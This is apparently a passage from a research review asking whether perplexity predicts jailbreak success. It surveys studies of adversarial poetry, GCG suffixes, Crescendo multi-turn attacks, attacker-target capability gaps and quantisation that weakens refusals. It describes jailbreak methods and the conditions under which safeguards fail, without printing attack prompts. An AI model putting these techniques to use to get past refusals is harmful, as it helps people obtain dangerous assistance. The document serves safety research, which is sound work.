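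The researchers scored every five-word stretch of each prompt with Gemma 2 9B and kept the lowest log-likelihood, which marks the most surprising stretch. This averaged −54.6 for the new questions, −48.2 for the original requests and −144.8 for GCG prompts. The new questions averaged 101 characters, compared with 86 for the original requests. A large gain in success therefore didn't require a large rise in surprisal or length. But the new questions included details from the harmful answers, so their content had also changed, and the study didn't test whether the more surprising questions worked more often.

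### Requests in verse

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) found the largest effect of style in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful requests into poems and sent both versions to 25 models. The average success rate rose from 8.08% for prose to 43.07% for poems.

Each prompt got one response, so extra attempts can't explain the gap. Verse raised the attack success rate on 24 of the 25 models, so the result doesn't depend on a few of them. The increase ranged from less than one percentage point on GPT-5 nano to 67.9 points on DeepSeek's chat-v3.1. On the remaining model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate fell from 2.27% to 0.60%.

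Bisconti and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, though verse may well have higher perplexity than prose. They also didn't report the prompts' lengths. The poems introduced metaphor, imagery and often a story, any of which could hide the purpose of a request. The researchers checked that each poem stayed in the same category of harm, which is a looser test than checking that it asked for the same information. They acknowledge not isolating which feature of the poems weakened refusals.

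The success rates also can't separate caution from poor understanding, because refusals counted as safe and so, presumably, did harmless misreadings of a metaphor. Three model judges voted on whether each response was unsafe, and people labelled a sample of 600 to check the judges. A response could count as unsafe if it engaged approvingly with the request, even if it gave no practical help.

A follow-up could write each request in four ways: literal prose, literal verse, metaphorical prose and metaphorical verse. If only the metaphorical versions weakened refusals, hidden intent would be the better explanation. If literal verse weakened them too, researchers could test whether perplexity predicted success among literal poems of the same length.

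### The missing direct test

A limited literature search found no published study that varied a prompt's perplexity while keeping its request, framing and length fixed. For garbled attacks, the closest work is by Boreiko and colleagues, who limited perplexity during the search for attack prompts but did not compare matched wordings.

*ASTPrompter* (2024) varied how much weight an automated attacker gave to low perplexity. When perplexity counted for less and success for more, the attacker wrote stranger text. But among the prompts it produced, those with lower perplexity succeeded more often, as they did for the rival methods. These findings are compatible because the first compares settings of the attacker and the second compares individual prompts. Neither comparison uses matched versions of the same request, so differences in content could explain the results.

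Rewording a prompt always changes more than its perplexity, so researchers could change the model instead. They could train one copy of a model on harmless text in an unusual style, such as verse, and another on the same amount of ordinary prose, then give both copies the same harmful poems. Verse should be more predictable to the first copy. The second copy is necessary because, as Vega and colleagues note, earlier work found that extra training on harmless data can itself weaken safety. The design would still be imperfect because the first copy might also become better at understanding verse.

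Existing data could give a quicker but weaker answer. Addepalli and colleagues collected one response to each of their plain paraphrases, and about 2,200 of the paraphrases, spread over 67 requests, appeared to succeed against GPT-4o. Anyone with access to the prompts and responses could calculate perplexities, match the paraphrases on length and have people check their meaning. Comparing successes with failures for the same request would then show whether perplexity predicts compliance among ordinary wordings.

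## Comparing models with lower and higher perplexity

Researchers compute each model's perplexity on the same reference text, such as a collection of news articles, to study whether models that predict ordinary text well are easier or harder to jailbreak. This score does not depend on the attack prompts.

### What a model's perplexity reflects

A model's perplexity depends on the reference text. A model trained mostly on code may predict programs well and novels badly, and a model that saw the text in training can have low perplexity because it memorized the text. A fair comparison therefore requires text written after every model's training data ends. It should also use bits per byte, because models have different tokenizers.

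Chat training can raise a model's perplexity without making it less capable. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained on human feedback put almost all the next-token probability on a single token, more so than base models, which have only been pretrained. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that such models may also lose their calibration, meaning their probabilities no longer match how often things happen.

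Suppose five words are equally likely to come next in a text. A base model assigns each a probability of 0.2, so its perplexity is 5. A chat model assigns 0.9 to one of the five words and 0.025 to each of the others. Its perplexity is about 19.5, although any word it generated would fit.

Developers usually do safety training at the same stage as chat training. In a sample that mixes base and chat models, the models with higher perplexity could therefore look safer simply because they had learned to refuse harmful requests.

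Size, training data and release date cause similar problems. Larger models and models trained on more text usually have lower perplexity, and newer models often have both advantages. Newer models also have different safety training, which isn't always better. Among the Llama models that Boreiko and colleagues attacked, the oldest, Llama 2-7B, was the most robust. If the newer ones have lower perplexity, their greater vulnerability could still be due to a change in safety training.

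### Evidence from substitutes for perplexity

A brief search found no study that correlates perplexity with attack success across separately trained models. Several large studies instead relate attack success to model size, benchmark scores or general behaviour. Size and benchmark scores tend to correlate with perplexity, but neither measures it.

#### Model size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested ten Pythia models, the largest about 1,500 times the size of the smallest. All ten were pretrained on the same public dataset, so size should be a fairly good substitute for perplexity within this family. They trained the models to classify text, then added adversarial suffixes to the text. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly without the suffix, so that ordinary classification errors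 weren't mistaken for vulnerability.

Larger models were often more robust, but not on every task. On film reviews, GCG attacks succeeded against the smallest model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size didn't seem to help.

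The pattern was clearer for Qwen2.5 chat models given harmful requests. Each larger model was more robust than the last. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the chat models had received, unlike the classifiers.

Adversarial training, which means training the classifiers on attacked examples, reduced attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

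Robustness can therefore change greatly while size and pretraining stay the same. But Howe and colleagues replaced the part of each model that predicts the next token, so only the original models have a perplexity, not the classifiers.

#### Ability relative to the attacker

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used language models to attack 29 target models, testing more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that the attackers would cooperate, and gave every target the same cautious system prompt. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

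They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and defined the gap between attacker and target as:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here a is the attacker's score and t is the target's. The typical curve across targets was:

$$\log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = 1.73 \times \text{gap} - 0.79$$

The best attackers scored about 62%. According to this curve, such an attacker would succeed on about 51% of requests against a target that scored 50%, but only 9% against a target that scored 80%. If the curve held for an attacker that scored 90%, the two rates would be about 95% and 65%.

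A model's attack success rate therefore depends on how strong the attacker is. If more capable models tend to have lower perplexity, low-perplexity models will look very safe in a study with weak attackers and much less safe in a study with strong attackers, even though their perplexity and safety training are the same in both.

Four early Llama models (the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3-8B) were far more robust than their ability scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that unusually heavy safety training is the reason. They excluded these four when they fitted the relation between a target model's ability and its vulnerability. Ability explained 83% of the variation in vulnerability among the remaining models, and would explain less in the full set. Predictions based on perplexity might well underestimate the robustness of the same four models, because perplexity doesn't measure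 safety training either.

#### Small models of similar size

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 chat models from 15 families, none with more than about 5 billion parameters. They sent each model 70 harmful questions, both plainly and using 11 jailbreak attacks. One attack, Crescendo, starts with harmless conversation and moves towards the harmful goal over several turns.

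Models of almost the same size differed greatly:

| Model | Plain requests | Crescendo | Average over all 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 10.0% | 48.6% | 38.4% |
| Fox-1-1.6B | 24.3% | 44.3% | 40.1% |
| StableLM-2-1.6B-Chat | 75.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 71.4% | 35.7% | 58.5% |

Across all 59 models, the rank correlation between size and average attack success was only 0.11. Correlations were stronger for scores on MMLU, an older and easier version of the test Panfilov and colleagues used. Models with higher scores answered fewer plain harmful requests (−0.71) but were more vulnerable to Crescendo (+0.54).

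One explanation is that a more able model recognises an openly harmful request but can also follow a long, indirect one, which a weaker model may lose track of. MobiLlama-1B answered 64.3% of plain harmful requests but only 8.6% under the Crescendo attack, and the MobiLlama family gave some of the least relevant responses to complex attacks. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the model didn't understand the prompt, as can also happen with very strange prompts.

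If more capable models tend to have lower perplexity, low-perplexity models might resist plain harmful requests better but indirect ones worse. Averaging results across attacks could hide both effects. Wang, He and colleagues report some perplexities, but these are for the text of successful harmful responses, and a few are low only because the model repeated itself.

#### General behaviour

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, asked whether a few responses are enough to predict how vulnerable a model is. They sent the same prompts to 79 models, converted the responses into vectors, and placed models with similar responses near each other. They then predicted each model's jailbreak success rate from the known rates of its neighbours. The actual rates came from 2,622 prompts.

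The best test of such a method is whether it predicts better than the average success rate of other models from the same provider. With five prompts, a combination of the neighbours' rates and the model's own results passed this test. With 50 prompts, the combination identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for guessing.

Most of that accuracy came from testing the model directly. With 50 prompts, the combination gave 84% of the weight to the model's own success rate on those prompts and 16% to its neighbours. With one prompt, it gave the neighbours 83%. Responses to harmless prompts also helped, so a model's general behaviour carries some information about its safety.

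Helm and colleagues didn't test perplexity as a predictor. A future study could add it to their data and see whether it gives better predictions than the provider's average. If it doesn't, a correlation with perplexity may reflect only which company made the model.

### How many models a study needs

Even a study that measured perplexity directly would struggle with a small sample. The usual test of a correlation r among n independent models is:

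$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

With ten models, the correlation between perplexity and vulnerability must have an absolute value above 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. A positive correlation just above that has a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.90, so it is barely enough to show the direction of the relation. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of ten models would detect it only about 13% of the time, and any significant positive result would be at least double the true value. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 85 independent models.

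Models from one developer aren't independent, since they often share training data, a tokenizer and a method of safety training. Ten models from three developers could provide little more information than three independent models. With three independent points, a correlation would have to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

The same problem affects the small-model results. With 59 independent models, a correlation is significant if its absolute value is above about 0.26, but with 15, one per family, it must be above about 0.51. By that stricter threshold, the correlation of −0.71 for plain requests would still be significant and the correlation of +0.54 for Crescendo would barely be, before any correction for the number of tests. The right sample size is probably between 15 and 59.

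One or two models can also determine the result. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, four of the six models refused every prompt, so a correlation between perplexity and attack success would depend almost entirely on the perplexities and attack success rates of Phi-4 and Granite.

A study can reduce these problems by giving each developer its own baseline, as the earlier regression did for attack families, and by reporting how the result changes after leaving out each developer in turn.

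### Comparing versions of the same model

Comparing versions of one model removes many differences between developers. It also shows whether perplexity and safety move together when something specific changes.

#### Checkpoints from one training run

During pretraining, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Later checkpoints generally have lower perplexity on ordinary text but the same architecture and tokenizer. Researchers could give several checkpoints identical safety training, then attack each one. None of the studies above reports this experiment with a chat model.

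Later checkpoints also contain more knowledge and follow instructions better, so the comparison would confound perplexity with ability. Testing each checkpoint on harmless tasks would help separate the two. Twenty checkpoints from one training run also amount to a single sample, so the experiment would need repeating with other models.

#### Different safety training

Wang, He and colleagues tested the opposite case, keeping the base model the same and varying only the later training. They compared two versions of MiniCPM-2B, one trained only on example answers and one that also went through a stage rewarding the answers people preferred. The extra stage raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 18.6% to 45.7%, possibly because it taught the model to be helpful without enough examples of when to refuse.

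They also tested small models trained on the responses of a larger DeepSeek model. One 1.5-billion-parameter model had an average attack success rate of 28.9%. Two others of that size, whose training examples included reasoning about safety, had rates of 6.7% and 1.6%.

Nobody reported perplexity for these versions, so it is unclear whether it changed. The differences between them still show how much the later training matters. A correlation across developers would have to be very strong to be detectable despite differences this large.

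#### Before and after compression

Compression offers the most direct evidence because the compressed model can be compared with the original. Developers often save memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. This can make the model worse at both predicting text and refusing harmful requests.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) compressed only the cache that stores a model's calculations about earlier tokens. They tested 11 chat models from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and counted how many of the prompts each model refused before compression it complied with afterward.

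With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, but it lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench. With a 3-bit cache, Llama 3.1-8B's perplexity rose to 31.0, but it lost only 1.7% of its refusals. In other models, large increases in perplexity did coincide with large losses of refusals. At 6 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose by a factor of about 1,800 and its refusals collapsed.

A large rise in perplexity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large loss of refusals. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of the model's internal activity, while perplexity reflects everything the model does. Noise in that part can weaken refusals while hardly affecting the prediction of ordinary text. Their results for Qwen fit this account, since keeping only the first two of its 28 layers at full precision cut the loss of refusals at 4 bits from 90.3%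 to 1.9%.

These tests used plain harmful requests, so they don't show how the models would respond to fluent jailbreaks or optimised suffixes. Some of the apparent compliance may also be broken text, since Qwen's score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.5% to 16.8% at 6 bits. This concern is weaker for Mistral, whose perplexity barely changed.

Compressing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can have a similar effect. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, report that models can keep a low perplexity while becoming significantly less safe. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 versions of six models using measures of quality other than perplexity, such as how closely answers matched reference answers. After one kind of 4-bit compression, Llama 3.2-1B's refusal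 rate for harmful requests fell by 68 percentage points, while its quality score rose by 8 points.

Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety within each model, for 36 pairs of measures. In every pair, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. This is weak evidence that models have opposite relations between quality and safety, because chance would produce nearly the same result. If quality and safety were unrelated, six independent correlations would all have the same sign only about 3% of the time, so about 35 of the 36 pairs would have mixed signs. The individual cases are stronger evidence because the losses of refusals are so large.

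Compression doesn't always make a model easier to attack. Wang, He and colleagues found that compressed versions of Qwen2.5 were slightly more robust on average across their 12 methods, especially against attacks that search for suffixes.

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found in *Jagged Robustness* that the result can depend on the prompt. They searched for one suffix that would make the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B comply and the original refuse. On 426 new requests, compliance with the suffix rose from 44.1% to 46.2% on the compressed model and fell from 35.9% to 32.6% on the original. The changes are small, but the same suffix moved compliance in opposite directions on the two models, so its effect can't depend on the wording alone.

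Agnihotri and colleagues' results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B show why judges need checking here too. With 4-bit compression, compliance rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but the share of repetitive, incoherent responses rose from 3% to 42%. They didn't measure perplexity for either model.

### When the model isn't the whole system

Helm and colleagues accessed their models through an online service and counted a provider's block as a refusal, so some of their success rates may reflect the provider's filters as well as the model. Two products with equally vulnerable models could have different success rates if only one has a separate classifier that checks requests or answers.

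The system prompt also affects a model's vulnerability. Helm and colleagues gave Gemma 3-4B 100 different system prompts and found success rates from 22.1% to 79.6%, a range wider than the gap between most of the small models in the table above. The model's weights were the same each time, so its perplexity on a reference text, scored without a system prompt, would also have been the same.

Models with public weights are best for this comparison because researchers can set the system prompt, run the models without outside filters, and calculate their perplexity.
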